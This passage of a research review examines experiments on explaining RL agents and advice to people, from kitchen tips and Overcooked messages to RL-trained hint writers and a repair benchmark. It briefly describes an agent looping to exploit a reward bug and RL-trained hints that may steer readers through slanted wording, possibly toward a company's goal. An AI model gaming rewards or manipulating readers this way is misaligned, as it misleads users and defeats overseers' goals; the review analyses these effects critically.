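| B: On the next square, go right again | 4 | −21 | 13 | 4 × 34 / 100 = 1.36 |

An algorithm that looked for the most common difference between people and the agent would choose tip A, which gains nothing, whereas Bastani and colleagues' method would choose tip B.

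The same example shows how the approximation can fail. Tip A sends 60 more people to the square above the pit. If one in ten of them steps down, as before, the tip will lower the score by about 2 points per run, although its estimated gain is zero. The estimate leaves out mistakes that people make in places they reach only because of the tip.

*Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* criticizes the method on these grounds. The objection is sound, but allowing for people's later mistakes requires a good model of how they play. The chess study used 256 million positions to train one, while Bastani and colleagues had fewer than 200 players for each kitchen. Bastani and colleagues also report that the tips did not much change which states people reached. This seems a little inconsistent with their explanation that one of the rival tips failed because people who follow a tip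 end up in unfamiliar situations and have to learn what to do there.

### From a trained policy to one sentence

To estimate Q*, the researchers used RL to train a small neural network to run the kitchen. A second model learned from the network's play to predict the total reward each action leads to. The algorithm compared these predictions with the decisions of people who had played without tips, 183 in the fully staffed kitchen and 172 in the understaffed one.

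The algorithm used data from only the slowest quarter of these players, who had the most to gain. In the understaffed kitchen, the expected saving was 4.4 steps for them and 1.8 for players in general. The algorithm selected the same tips when it used everyone's data.

The algorithm's first rules were too specific, such as one for who should cook the second burger. People struggled to use them in pilot tests, so the algorithm merges rules that assign the same task to the same worker. For example, two rules about the server cooking particular burgers become "Server should cook twice". This tip is easy to remember, but it leaves out when the server should cook. In the best plan, the server chops once and then cooks twice in a row.

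The algorithm also discards any tip that applies in less than 10% of the recorded states, because its estimated value would be unreliable. This filter can remove advice about rare disasters. On the grid, it would discard tip B, whose condition holds on only about 3% of steps. A second filter discards tips that contradict the expert more than half of the time. A tip could still pass this filter if the expert often did something else, so the method doesn't guarantee that a tip is true of the policy it came from.

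For comparison, the researchers used a tip that earlier players had chosen, after finishing their games, as the most useful of 13 or 14 suggestions. Another tip came from a simpler algorithm that scored actions by how often the expert took them and ignored their value.

| Source of the tip | Fully staffed | Understaffed |
|---|---|---|
| Value-based algorithm | Chef should never plate | Server should cook twice |
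| Earlier players | Strategically leave some workers idle | Server should cook once |
| Frequency-based algorithm | Chef should chop once | Sous-chef should plate twice |

The earlier players' tip for the understaffed kitchen is partly right, but following it rules out the best time. Even the top performers among them chose this tip.

### Completion times

The researchers randomly assigned new players from Mechanical Turk to one of the three tips or to no tip. In one experiment, 1,317 people played the fully staffed kitchen three times. In the other, 1,011 people played it twice and then the understaffed kitchen four times. During those first two rounds, everyone saw "Chef should never plate", including the group that later received no tip. When the chef left, the researchers told all the players that the best strategy had changed.

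Bastani and colleagues give the average number of steps for each round in their online appendix:

| Kitchen and round | No tip | Value-based tip | Earlier players' tip | Frequency-based tip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully staffed, 1 | 26.03 | 25.04 | 26.16 | 26.01 |
| Fully staffed, 2 | 24.46 | 23.29 | 25.06 | 24.71 |
| Fully staffed, 3 | 23.86 | 22.99 | 24.06 | 24.04 |
| Understaffed, 1 | 38.73 | 38.19 | 38.26 | 38.74 |
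| Understaffed, 2 | 38.21 | 37.77 | 37.85 | 38.38 |
| Understaffed, 3 | 38.17 | 37.25 | 37.62 | 38.42 |
| Understaffed, 4 | 37.82 | 37.14 | 37.62 | 38.37 |

The main article gives 22.5 steps, not 22.99, for the value-based group's last fully staffed round. In both kitchens, this group was significantly faster in the final round than each of the other three groups. The largest p-value was 0.006, for the comparison with the group given the earlier players' tip in the understaffed kitchen.

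The average gains are modest. In the last understaffed round, the value-based tip saved 0.68 steps compared with no tip, about 18% of the gap to the best possible time and just over a third of the predicted 1.8 steps. By the averages in the table, people without a tip nearly matched the tip group's first-round result in their second round, with 38.21 steps against 38.19, although Bastani and colleagues write that this took four rounds.

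The results are more impressive for the share of people who found the best solution. In the last understaffed round, 19% of the value-based group finished in 34 steps, the best time, compared with less than 1% of every other group. In the easier, fully staffed kitchen, 35% of people given the value-based tip achieved the best time, compared with 24% to 29% in the other groups. However, the understaffed comparison with the earlier players' tip is uneven, because anyone who followed that tip could not finish in 34 steps.

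The tip "Sous-chef should plate twice" is also part of the best plan, yet people who saw it finished later than people who saw no tip. Plating comes at the end, when it is too late to change much, and the bottleneck is cooking.

The researchers excluded many people, including those who failed an attention check or took more than 45 steps in a round. Nearly half of the 1,965 people who started the second experiment are missing from the results. If one tip had caused more people to fail, the exclusions would have made that tip look better than it was. This probably didn't happen on a large scale, because the four groups ended up with similar numbers of people (244 to 271, according to the 2020 working paper *Learning Best Practices*).

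Given groups of that size, the tip's advantage over no help is roughly 0.4 standard deviations. Das and Chernova's study was much smaller and would usually have missed an effect of this size from its highlighted moves.

### Why people ignored good advice

The researchers counted people as complying with a tip if their play was consistent with it, whether or not they meant to follow it. Compliance with every tip rose from round to round. Compliance with "Server should cook twice" more than doubled over the four rounds but stayed well below compliance with "Server should cook once". The higher compliance with "Server should cook once" is little evidence that the tip changed what people did, because people who had seen no tip let the server cook once about as often.

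Players also made significantly fewer negative comments about "Server should cook once", although it helped them less. Many objected that the server was too slow to cook twice. Some players who came to value the better tip had ignored it at first. One wrote that it "seemed counter intuitive since they're slow", but tried it after running into trouble and did better. Another player tried it twice, did badly and gave up.

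A follow-up experiment with 1,496 people tested whether they would finish faster if they followed the tip more often. Everyone received the value-based tip for the understaffed kitchen. One group also earned the maximum bonus in the first two understaffed rounds if the server cooked twice. A second group read that most of the best players had used this rule and had finished in 34 steps, and a third got both the bonus offer and the message. A fourth group saw "Server should cook once" for one round before the real tip, to get them used to the idea.

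| Added to the tip | Increase in final-round compliance | Effect on final time |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | 18% | 0.4 steps faster |
| Message about the best players | 8% | No significant change |
| Payment and message | 13% | No significant change |

The gradual introduction did not meaningfully raise compliance. Some participants' comments suggest that the intermediate step confused them.

Bastani and colleagues conclude that compliance alone may not improve performance, since a person can let the server cook twice and still organize everything else badly. That is a fair interpretation of the results for the two groups that saw the message. But they understate the payment group's improvement by calling it a "mere 0.4 steps". The tip had saved only 0.68 steps compared with no tip, so paying people to try it increased the saving by more than half. The evidence for this gain is not strong (p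 = 0.03), but if the gain is real, getting people to try an unlikely-looking idea early on helps considerably.

The researchers also ran a pilot study to see whether people would reject advice from a machine. Telling players that an AI algorithm had produced the tip made no significant difference, but only 90 people completed the study, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

### Finding the rest of the plan

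Bastani and colleagues list eight requirements for finishing the understaffed game in 34 steps. The tip "Server should cook twice" covers one of them. The 19% who achieved the best time must have worked out the other seven or found them by experimenting.

To see how people built on a tip, the researchers checked whether each group's play also agreed with tips it had not seen. People who saw the value-based tip increasingly had the sous-chef plate twice, as the frequency-based tip recommends. They also tended to have the server chop exactly once, which is part of the best plan but was not in any group's tip. People who saw the frequency-based tip learned to follow it but did not learn the rest of the best plan.

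This is good evidence that one well-chosen sentence can change more than the decision it mentions, but weaker evidence that people understood the plan. The kitchen has only 12 tasks and two workers, so changing one assignment limits the others. A server who spends 24 steps cooking has less time to chop, so the sous-chef has to chop more, whether or not the player has seen why that is better. The understaffed rounds were also all identical, so a player could improve by repeating what had worked and adjusting one assignment at a time.

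A new kitchen with different working times would be a better test of understanding. A player who had only memorized "Server should cook twice" would follow it even where the server was too slow to be worth using, while one who understood the idea of sharing the bottleneck work would find a new split.

### The gap between the person and the policy

The explanations in earlier sections try to describe an action, a run or a policy. A kitchen tip depends as much on the reader as on the policy. If players had already let the server cook twice, the tip taken from the same trained policy would have been different. The tip can be so short largely because it leaves out what people already do well.

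The tip describes only a small part of the policy, so someone who read it would probably do badly on a test of predicting the expert's decisions. But most of a full description would be wasted on a person trying to run the kitchen, because people in pilot tests could not use several tips at once, even when all of them belonged to the best plan.

Fuller descriptions can help people when the strategy is simple enough. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2021) reports that flowcharts of machine-discovered decision rules improved people's planning in three kinds of problem, and helped more than training with feedback on their performance. Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues turned such strategies into step-by-step instructions, which helped people plan a road trip and choose a mortgage. None of these experiments compared a full description with a tip chosen to fill a gap,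 so they don't show which works better on the same task.

### Advice without a reason

"Server should cook twice" arguably doesn't explain anything, because it tells people what to do without saying why. It is in effect an action-only hint that applies to a whole game instead of a single move. The experiments show that this kind of hint can help, but they can't show what adding a reason would do. The chess study tried to test that by giving reasons for each move.

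Bastani and colleagues write that their method works as long as people "can understand both the tip and its rationale", and that people need experience to see why a tip is correct. However, the players had to work out the rationale themselves. The researchers infer from the players' improving play and comments that they did so. The survey asked players what they thought of the tip and how they had used it, but did not test whether they could explain why the tip worked.

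The message about the best players was the closest the researchers came to adding a reason. It gave people grounds to believe the tip but no help in using it, and it made them more likely to comply but not significantly faster. Explaining why the tip works might improve both compliance and speed. The tip could read, "The server should cook twice, because otherwise the sous-chef has to do most of the cooking and has too little time for everything else." Players could then see why the server should cook despite being slow, and what to do with the time the sous-chef gains.

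Such a sentence should help most in the first understaffed round, when most people still ignored the tip. By the fourth round, many had discovered the tip's value by trial and error, so a reason might help them learn it sooner without changing their final times. Comparing only final times could miss this benefit.

The tip also stayed on the screen in every round that the researchers compared, so the results measure assisted performance. A four-word tip is easier to remember than a long list of recommended moves, so people might well have kept their advantage without it on the screen. One more round without the tip would have tested this.

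## Working alongside an agent: explanations given during the task

When a person and an agent cook together, a message such as "I'm going to get an onion" can save the person a wasted trip. But the person has to read it while controlling their own cook. Such messages also go out of date within seconds, unlike the kitchen tip "Server should cook twice", which never changed, so players had to read it only once.

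### Building a house in Minecraft

Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues ran early experiments on this problem in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build things (*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, 2022). A person and a computer-controlled helper had to make a house from 89 parts. The helper could gather materials and craft some of the parts, but only the person could build. The researchers designed the helper's policy by hand as a set of small decision trees, so it was not an RL agent.

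People saw no explanation, a short phrase stating the helper's current choice, or the decision tree with the active branch highlighted. In the first experiment, 48 people watched the game and answered questions about it every two minutes. Both kinds of explanation improved their understanding of how the helper made decisions, but only the tree significantly improved their predictions of what it would do next.

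In the second experiment, the researchers timed 30 people building the house. The 13 slower players finished significantly sooner with the short phrase than with the tree or no explanation. The 17 faster players took longer with explanations than without. People nevertheless rated the helper with the tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the helper without explanations.

The tree was best for prediction and did well in the ratings, but it didn't make either group faster. Paleja and colleagues suspect that the faster players already had a good idea of what the helper would do, so the explanations only distracted them. These players were also slower when the screen showed both how the helper interpreted their actions and how it chose its next one, which fits this account. However, the researchers divided people into two groups after seeing how fast they built the house alone,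 and both groups were small, so the opposite effects need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

### A cook with a manager and a worker

In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) tested similar short messages with an agent trained by RL. They used Overcooked-AI, a cooking game that researchers often use to study cooperation. Two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then plate and serve it. In the study's kitchen, a narrow path runs around a central counter, so the cooks easily get in each other's way, and the best strategy is to pass things across the counter.

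The agent has two levels. The upper level, the manager, selects one of 12 subtasks, such as "pick up onion from dispenser" or "serve soup", and the lower level, the worker, chooses the individual moves that carry it out. If the manager selects the onion subtask, the worker steers the cook towards the onions and picks one up. If the manager then switches to a dish, the worker turns the cook around.

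A message that names the subtask is more faithful than a Frogger rationale, because the subtask determines the agent's next moves. But the message gives no reason for the manager's choice, and it may not stay true for long, because the manager chooses again at every time step, about ten times a second, and has no plan beyond its current choice.

In a pilot test, eight graduate students received a new message at every step. They could hardly understand the messages or react to them in time, and concentrated on the game instead. The manager also often switched subtasks briefly while the cook's work was going steadily, so many messages were useless to a teammate. Such switching is normal for this kind of agent, but it confuses people when messages present each choice as an intention.

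The final system sends a message only when one of four triggers occurs:

| Trigger | When it occurs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | The person is on the agent's target square or close to its path | "Excuse me, I want to [subtask]" |
| Critical path | The agent starts an essential step, such as adding the last onion | "I'll [subtask]" |
| Distance | The agent has walked a set distance since the last message | "I'm going to [subtask]" |
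| Subtask change | The manager switches to a new subtask | "Now I'll [subtask]" |

After each message, the system waits at least six seconds before sending another, which allows at most 14 messages in an 80-second game. Written messages stay on the screen for four seconds. The Lunar Lander researchers shortened their text by removing and grouping reasons, whereas this system mainly reduces how often people have to read. The drawback of the long pause is that the manager makes about 60 new choices before the system can announce a change of plan.

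### Scores, workload and broken announcements

The 38 participants, most of them experienced gamers, each played four games. Fourteen played without messages, 14 saw messages at the bottom of the screen, and 10 heard the same messages in a synthetic voice. The table includes estimates for the first and last games, based on each group's average score and rate of improvement. For example, the first game comes 1.5 games before the midpoint, so the group without messages started at about 125 − 1.5 × 4.6 = 118.

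| Measure | No messages | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average team score | 125 | 113 | 116 |
| Improvement per game | 4.6 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| Estimated score, first game | 118 | 101 | 99 |
| Estimated score, last game | 132 | 125 | 133 |
| Felt bond with the agent (1–7) | 4.65 | 4.26 | 3.23 |

Teams with messages scored on average 11 points (about half the value of one soup) less than teams without them. This difference was not significant (p = 0.14), but the study could reliably detect only large effects, so it doesn't rule out that the messages did moderate harm.

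Both groups that received messages improved faster than the group without them, but they started further behind and at best caught up. Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that the messages may have helped people adapt to the agent. The estimates support a less favorable interpretation, that the messages may have distracted people until they learned to use or ignore them. The faster improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.087). In the shorter conference version, the group without messages improved by 5.4 points per game instead of 4.6, and the evidence for faster improvement with messages is weaker (p = 0.158).

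Workload ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. People who read the messages rated mental demand at 3.1 out of 7, and people who heard them rated it at 3.2. Trust did not differ significantly either (p = 0.78), although people's answers to the two trust questions were not very consistent with each other.

The clearest difference was that people who heard the agent's messages felt a significantly weaker bond with it than either of the other groups did. Fernandes and Sardinha think that a spoken announcement sounds like a promise, which the manager often breaks. One participant in the text group noticed that the agent kept announcing one action and doing another, and started watching its actions instead. Text was also easier to miss, and another participant noticed the messages only in the last game.

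This explanation is plausible, but people may simply have disliked the voice, which came from a browser's speech program and varied in quality from computer to computer. The conference version also reports no significant differences in any of the ratings. Researchers could test the explanation directly by checking the game records for how often the agent finished the subtasks it announced, and whether people felt a weaker bond when it left more of them unfinished.

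### Arrows help where paths cross

Showing people an agent's plans can improve teamwork in the same game. In *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a separate neural network to predict an RL agent's next three moves, which the game displayed as arrows on the kitchen floor. Some of the 87 participants saw these predictions, some saw random arrows and some saw no arrows.

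The predictions significantly raised team scores in four of five kitchens, while random arrows did not help. In the fifth kitchen, one player could fill the pots while the other served the soup, so their paths hardly crossed and the arrows made no difference. This is good evidence that the arrows helped by preventing collisions and conflicting plans. People shown real predictions also felt better able to tell what the agent intended.

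An arrow appears where a collision might happen, whereas players have to look away to read a sentence at the bottom of the screen and then work out where the agent is heading. But the game with arrows also ran at half the speed of Fernandes and Sardinha's, which gave people more time to use the arrows. Comparing arrows and sentences in the same game would show whether the format or the speed mattered.

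People had trouble with written messages in another cooking game too. In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had 68 people make burgers with an agent controlled by a language model rather than an RL policy. Teams that exchanged no messages had the highest average scores, about 177 and 181 with two versions of the agent. Teams averaged about 169 and 170 when only the agent sent messages, and about 164 and 165 when both the person and the agent could send them.

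Most people who received messages found it hard to pay attention to them and watched the agent's actions instead. But some who did read them avoided starting work the agent was already doing. The messages seem to have both helped and distracted people, with the distraction having the larger effect.

### Explaining between games or on request

One way to avoid distraction is to explain the agent between games. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) did this with decision trees trained by RL, again in Overcooked. Their 50 participants played in five groups of ten. People who studied the agent's tree between games did not score significantly better than those who played with the same agent without seeing its tree. Being able to edit the tree helped in one of the two kitchens, but at least part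 of that gain came from changing the agent rather than understanding it.

Another option is to let people choose when to see an explanation. *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (Amitai, Mirsky and Amir, 2025) tested this with 279 participants, in a task where a person walked to one of four workstations while an agent tried to guess which one and fetch the right tool. The agent guessed using a simple rule, not RL. Some participants always saw which workstations the agent had not yet ruled out, some could press a button to see them, and some never saw them.

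The three groups did not differ significantly in the number of steps, time taken, workload or satisfaction. The researchers conclude from written comments that the information improved people's experience of working with the agent. The comments are weak evidence, because ChatGPT identified the themes in them and one researcher checked those themes. People could also watch the agent move, and may have learned most of what they needed that way.

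A few well-timed messages can still help a team. *Socratic* (Seo, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated coach that watches two people work together and intervenes when their understanding of the task diverges. The coach significantly improved their performance with few interventions. It does not explain an RL agent, but a system that does could usefully intervene under the same condition. Fernandes and Sardinha's system has no model of what the person believes, so it may announce a subtask that the person has already worked out.

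### Learning to run a power plant

An agent that helps people during a task may also affect what they learn. In *Let people fail!*, Matarese, Rea and colleagues (2024) had people learn to run a simulated nuclear power plant without telling them its rules or the goal, which was to produce as much energy as possible without damaging the plant. Twenty-two people had help from a talking computer, 22 had help from a humanoid robot called iCub, and 11 worked alone.

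The computer and the robot used the same RL-trained decision tree to choose among 12 actions, such as adding water or moving the reactor's control rods. They could not carry out the actions and spoke only when asked. A person first indicated an action, and could then ask what the agent would do and why. After hearing the answer, the person could keep their choice or switch.

Half of the people with help received classical explanations, and the others received partner-aware ones, which took their intended action into account. This invented part of a tree shows the difference:

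- If the pressure is above 100, lower the rods.
- If it is not, and the water level is 25 or below, add water.
- Otherwise, do nothing.

Suppose the pressure is 80 and the water level is 20. The person wants to do nothing, but the agent recommends adding water. A classical explanation starts with the most important condition it hasn't yet used, which might be "because the pressure is not above 100". This is true, but it is also true when doing nothing is right. The partner-aware explanation uses the condition that separates the two choices, "because the water level is 25 or below".

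Partner-aware explanations did not significantly improve people's knowledge of the task. People who received them from the computer made decisions faster and took more actions than those who received classical ones, but this difference did not appear with the robot. After asking why and hearing a partner-aware explanation, people switched to the robot's suggestion 65% of the time and to the computer's 47% of the time.

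Matarese and colleagues conclude that these explanations made the robot more persuasive. But the computer group was in Germany and the robot group was in Italy, so the robot may not be the only reason for the difference. Switching was also usually sensible because the agent was an expert at the task. The switching rate therefore measures how much people relied on the agent, but not whether they relied on it too much.

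### More mistakes and more knowledge

During the 30 minutes of training, people who worked alone took more actions, produced more energy and damaged the plant more often than those with help. Everyone then ran the plant for another ten minutes, apparently without the agent, and took a test on how it worked.

People who had worked alone scored significantly higher on the test than three of the four groups with help, the exception being the group that received classical explanations from the robot. The researchers had expected people with help to learn more. The advantage of working alone came mainly from questions about particular situations in the plant. In the ten-minute run, the people who had worked alone did not perform significantly better or worse than the others. They seem to have understood the plant better without being measurably better at running it, but with a group of 11, the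 study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Matarese and colleagues think that people working alone learned more because they explored freely and made mistakes, while people with an expert beside them followed its suggestions uncritically. That may be right, but asking questions and listening to the answers also took time, so people with help had less practice. Giving everyone the same number of actions instead of the same number of minutes would separate these two possible causes. The study also had no group that could ask what to do but not why, so it can't show whether the reasons made learning better or worse.

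How people ask for help may also matter. In puzzles from Connect 4 and Othello, Li and colleagues found that people who put their own thinking into the chat tended to do better later, when they had no help (a correlation of 0.36), while those who asked directly for the solution tended to do worse (−0.22). This fits the idea that an agent's help does less harm when people keep working on the problem themselves.

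### Measuring help and harm separately

A final score combines the benefit of better coordination with the cost of distraction. The studies measured these two effects, and learning, to very different degrees:

| Study | Coordination | Distraction | Learning without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paleja and colleagues, Minecraft | Understanding and prediction of the helper, building time | Workload ratings | Not measured |
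| Fernandes and Sardinha | Team score, ratings of teamwork | Workload ratings, comments | Not measured |
| Wang and colleagues | Team score in kitchens with and without crossing paths | Not measured separately | Not measured |
| Zhang and colleagues | Team score, missed orders, wrong dishes and fires | Comments | Not measured |
| Matarese and colleagues | Not applicable, because the agent could not act | Decision times | Ten-minute run and knowledge test |

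None of the cooking studies reports how often the two cooks blocked each other. Gyevnar and Towers recommend counting this, as well as how often teammates attempt the same subtask. These counts would show whether a message improved coordination even if the score stayed the same.

Distraction is harder to measure. People rate their workload after a game, and Amitai and colleagues point out that this rating can miss a brief overload at a critical moment. Such an overload could show up in the game records if people stopped moving or walked into the agent more often in the seconds after a message appeared.

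## Choosing and testing explanations by their effect

Most of the systems described so far generate an explanation first, and researchers test afterwards whether it helps. Bastani and colleagues instead chose their kitchen tips for their expected gain, and three projects from 2026 apply the same idea to other kinds of text. One ranks written directions by how well a simulated reader can follow them, another trains a language model to write hints that lead people to correct decisions, and a third would score explanation methods by how much they help a program repair a faulty agent. All three need a substitute for the human reader because testing every candidate text on people would take too long.

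### Directions to a hidden treasure

Zhou, Besch and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*, had 50 people each write directions to a treasure on 24 maps, producing 1,200 messages averaging 21 words. The writers saw each whole map, but their readers would see only the squares around them. People wrote all of the messages, which describe routes, so the study does not test explanations of RL agents. It does address how to pick the most usable text from many that are roughly true, a problem that those explanations share.

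To rank the messages, the researchers had a language model, DeepSeek-R1, translate each one into two kinds of guidance for a planning program. A policy prior sets how likely each action should be in each place, and a value map scores how promising each place is. "Go up twice" mainly affects the policy prior, and "top-left corner" mainly affects the value map. The planner then searched for the treasure, seeing only nearby squares, as a human reader would. If the guidance was unusable or kept leading to dead ends, the language model translated the message again. After several attempts, the message received the score

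U = −a · (replans) − b · (shortest path) + c · (success rate)

Here "replans" is the average number of times the planner needed a new translation, and a, b and c are weights. The shortest path is the length of the best successful attempt, or the maximum number of steps if every attempt failed. With invented weights of 1, 0.1 and 5, two messages might compare like this:

| Message | Replans | Shortest path | Success rate | Score |
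|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names a landmark beside the treasure | 0.4 | 18 | 80% | −0.4 − 1.8 + 4.0 = 1.8 |
| Lists 15 separate moves | 2.0 | 15 | 40% | −2.0 − 1.5 + 2.0 = −1.5 |

The list of moves contains the shorter route, but misreading a single step ruins it. The formula counts only the best attempt towards the path length, so a message that usually causes long detours can look efficient after one lucky run.

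For each map, Zhou and colleagues used this score to pick a good, a medium and a bad message. Fifty people then looked for the treasures without messages, and 150 others had one message per map. People with messages took 7.7 fewer steps on average (95% interval: 6.1 to 9.1). Each improvement in message quality, from bad to medium or from medium to good, saved about 3.7 steps. The comparison between message qualities is more reliable than the comparison with no messages, because the same people read all three kinds of message, while the people without messages took part in a separate experiment.

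People took fewer steps with the messages but more time. A session of 24 maps averaged 13.5 minutes with messages and 10.9 without. The difference is about six seconds per map, roughly the time it takes to read 21 words. The instructions asked people to use as few steps as possible, so the extra reading was worthwhile here, but it might not be in a fast game such as Overcooked.

Another 50 people rated how helpful the messages were, and their ratings rose by about 18 points per quality level, apparently on a 100-point scale. Ratings and performance followed the same order across the three levels, which is unusual among the studies of explanations. This is probably because the raters could see the map and check whether the directions led to the treasure, while people who rate an explanation of an RL agent usually have nothing to check it against.

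The agreement was much weaker for individual messages. Of the 72 messages that people rated, the planner did very well with 19 that people did not rate highly, and people gave high ratings to 15 that the planner did not do well with. The messages that only people liked were twice as long, at 35 words against 17, and 60% of them counted out steps. People apparently took step counts as a sign of care, while the planner failed if even one count was wrong.

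Telling people what to do seems to have mattered most. Paths averaged 25 steps when messages included actions to take and 34 when they did not. These directions are more like the kitchen tips than like reasons. Each one applied to a single map, so the study measured how well people did with help, not whether they became better at finding treasure.

### Training a language model on people's decisions

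*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses RL to train the program that writes the explanations. There is no RL agent whose behavior needs explaining. Participants read short social media posts and decided whether a person or an AI had written them. A hint under each post listed things to look for, such as "Look for em dashes", but never included a verdict.

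The researchers collected 2,260 Reddit posts from before the release of ChatGPT and had GPT-5.4 summarize each one and write a new post from the summary. Three language models wrote hints for some of these posts, and 2,452 volunteers who saw the hints made 21,263 decisions about whether a human or an AI had written a post. They were right 51.3% of the time. They recognized 61.2% of the human posts but only 41.2% of the AI posts, probably in part because the hints often pointed to informal, human-sounding features in both kinds of post.

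These decisions were used to train a simulator of human readers. The language model Qwen 3.6 converts a post and its hint into a list of 5,120 numbers. Five small neural networks each use the list to estimate the probability that a person will answer "AI", and the simulator averages their estimates. On new posts it was right 71.0% of the time, compared with 60.8% for a version that received no hints, so it had learned that hints affect people's answers.

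Shu and colleagues consider 71.0% close to the best possible result, which they put at 72.9%, the share of decisions that match the majority answer for the same post and hint. This comparison is doubtful because each combination of post and hint received only about four decisions, so about 69% would have matched the majority even if everyone had guessed at random. The 72.9% therefore suggests that people's answers were hard to predict, and that even a perfect simulator would get only about two thirds of new ones right. The 71.0% is higher than that, perhaps because it measures agreement with the majority answer for each combination rather than with single decisions.

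The researchers then trained Qwen to write better hints. For each post it wrote eight, and each hint earned the reward

r = max(1 + log q, −5)

where q is the simulator's estimate of the probability that a person who reads the hint will answer correctly. If q is 0.5, the reward is 0.31. Raising q to 0.9 adds only 0.59 to that, while lowering it to 0.1 takes away 1.61, so the training mainly discourages hints that would mislead most readers. The algorithm compares each reward with the average of the eight and makes hints like the better ones more likely. Small penalties keep the hints short and stop the model from drifting too far from its original behavior.

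In the final experiment, 693 people made 7,455 decisions about posts that had played no part in the training. Each person saw hints from one of four versions of Qwen. The percentages are estimates that allow for differences between people and between posts:

| What the training rewarded | All posts | Human posts | AI posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions by simulated people | 63.7% | 66.6% | 60.7% |
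| Correct decisions by a simulator trained on a language model's answers | 55.1% | 61.8% | 48.2% |
| The model's own correct verdicts | 54.6% | 61.0% | 48.1% |
| Hints that a language model preferred | 51.0% | 57.6% | 44.3% |

The advantage over each of the other versions is large and statistically significant (p ≤ 0.001), which supports training explanations on how people use them. But the groups ranged from 119 to 230 people, which is far more uneven than random assignment with equal chances would produce. If more people dropped out of some groups than others, the comparison could be biased.

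The study also lacks both of the usual control groups. No one judged the posts without a hint, so we can't tell whether even the best hints were better than none. No one saw a verdict alone either, which is the equivalent of an action-only hint. The version of Qwen trained on its own verdicts was right 85.7% of the time in a test, so a person who copied its answers would probably have done far better than 63.7%. Shu and colleagues withheld verdicts because they wanted people to examine the post and decide for themselves.

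### Hints that give away the answer

People may not have decided for themselves, because a hint's wording can suggest the answer. Shu and colleagues give the example of an AI-written post whose author is "pumped but pretty nervous too". A hint could describe the same phrase as a neatly balanced contrast, which sounds like a machine, or as informal emotional language, which sounds like a person.

The researchers compiled a list of words that suggest an AI author, including "carefully balanced", "calibrated", "smooth" and "structured". All four appear in a sample hint from the best version, for an AI-written post about a student who has to build a computer processor. The other three versions' hints for the same post mention emotional vulnerability, which suggests a human author. In the first round of data, people recognized 65.3% of AI posts when the hint had an AI slant and 37.3% when it had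 a human slant. The posts also differed between these two groups, so the slant may not account for the whole gap.

A reader may therefore have learned little more than that "smooth" means AI. Qwen doesn't receive the correct answer when it writes a hint, but it can often work out who wrote a post, and the reward encourages it to convey this in any way that changes people's answers. As with Jacovi and Goldberg's random highlights, a reader can benefit from the signal without learning anything about the case.

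The same hint probably does more than give away the answer. It also points out that the post mentions building a processor but gives no concrete technical details, which a reader can check and which is a sensible reason for suspicion. Showing people the hints without the posts could help separate the two effects. If they still guessed the author correctly, the hints would be giving away the answer. People could also judge new posts after the hints had been removed, which would show whether they had learned what to look for.

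The danger is greater when the person who trains the explainer has a different goal from the reader. The reward requires only a target answer for each case, so a company could presumably set that target to "buy" or "approve". The same training would produce texts that lead people to that answer, whether or not it is in their interest.

### Repairing a broken agent

People also use explanations to find out what is wrong with a machine. *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) presents an early system that writes descriptions of a robot's policy and answers questions about it, partly to help non-experts diagnose faults. The system works with several kinds of controller, including some trained by RL.

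Rachum and colleagues propose to measure this kind of help with a benchmark called EvalXRL. They object that existing evaluations mostly calculate properties of an explanation, such as its compactness, or collect people's ratings and predictions. In EvalXRL, the researchers deliberately break an RL agent. A coding agent, meaning a language model that can write and run programs, then has to find the fault, change the code and retrain the agent. It can apply an explanation method as often as it likes, for example to test a new guess about the fault. The score depends on how well the repaired agent performs:

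score = (repaired − broken) / (clean − broken)

"Clean" is the performance of an agent that never had the fault. Scores below 0 count as 0 and scores above 1 count as 1.

The grid with the key and the door can show how this would work. Suppose that the agent can also put the key down, that a run ends after 20 steps, and that a bug pays the 8 points every time the agent picks the key up. The agent now stays in the corner, picking the key up and putting it down until time runs out. By the faulty count it earns 52 points, but under the original rules it earns 8 − 20 = −12. The clean agent earns 16, so the score is (points + 12) / 28. These are invented outcomes for four coding agents:

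| What the coding agent learns | What it changes | Points after retraining | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the code and the environment | Removes the key bonus, after which the agent only sometimes finds the exit | 2 | 0.50 |
| The agent expects 8 more points each time it puts the key down | Pays the bonus only once | 16 | 1.00 |
| The agent spends most of its time in the top left corner | Adds a heavy penalty for that corner, so the agent never fetches the key | −20 | −0.29, counted as 0 |
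| A plain description of the bug | Pays the bonus only once | 16 | 1.00 |

The top and bottom rows are the benchmark's two controls. The score of a coding agent with no explanation method measures how much it can fix from the code alone, and Rachum and colleagues would subtract that score from every other result. In the example, the explanation about expected points has a benefit of 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50. The score of a coding agent that is told the fault is a rough upper limit, which may be below 1 because a known bug can still be hard to fix.

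The explanation in the third row is true but does harm. Rachum and colleagues predict that at least one method will make repairs worse for at least one fault, most likely by reporting a real symptom that isn't the cause. They would therefore also publish the scores without the cut-off at 0, because the cut-off makes harm look like no effect. A useful additional control would be a coding agent that receives an equally long but uninformative text, like the empty explanations in the chess tactics study. This would show whether the content helped or whether the extra text merely prompted a more careful search.

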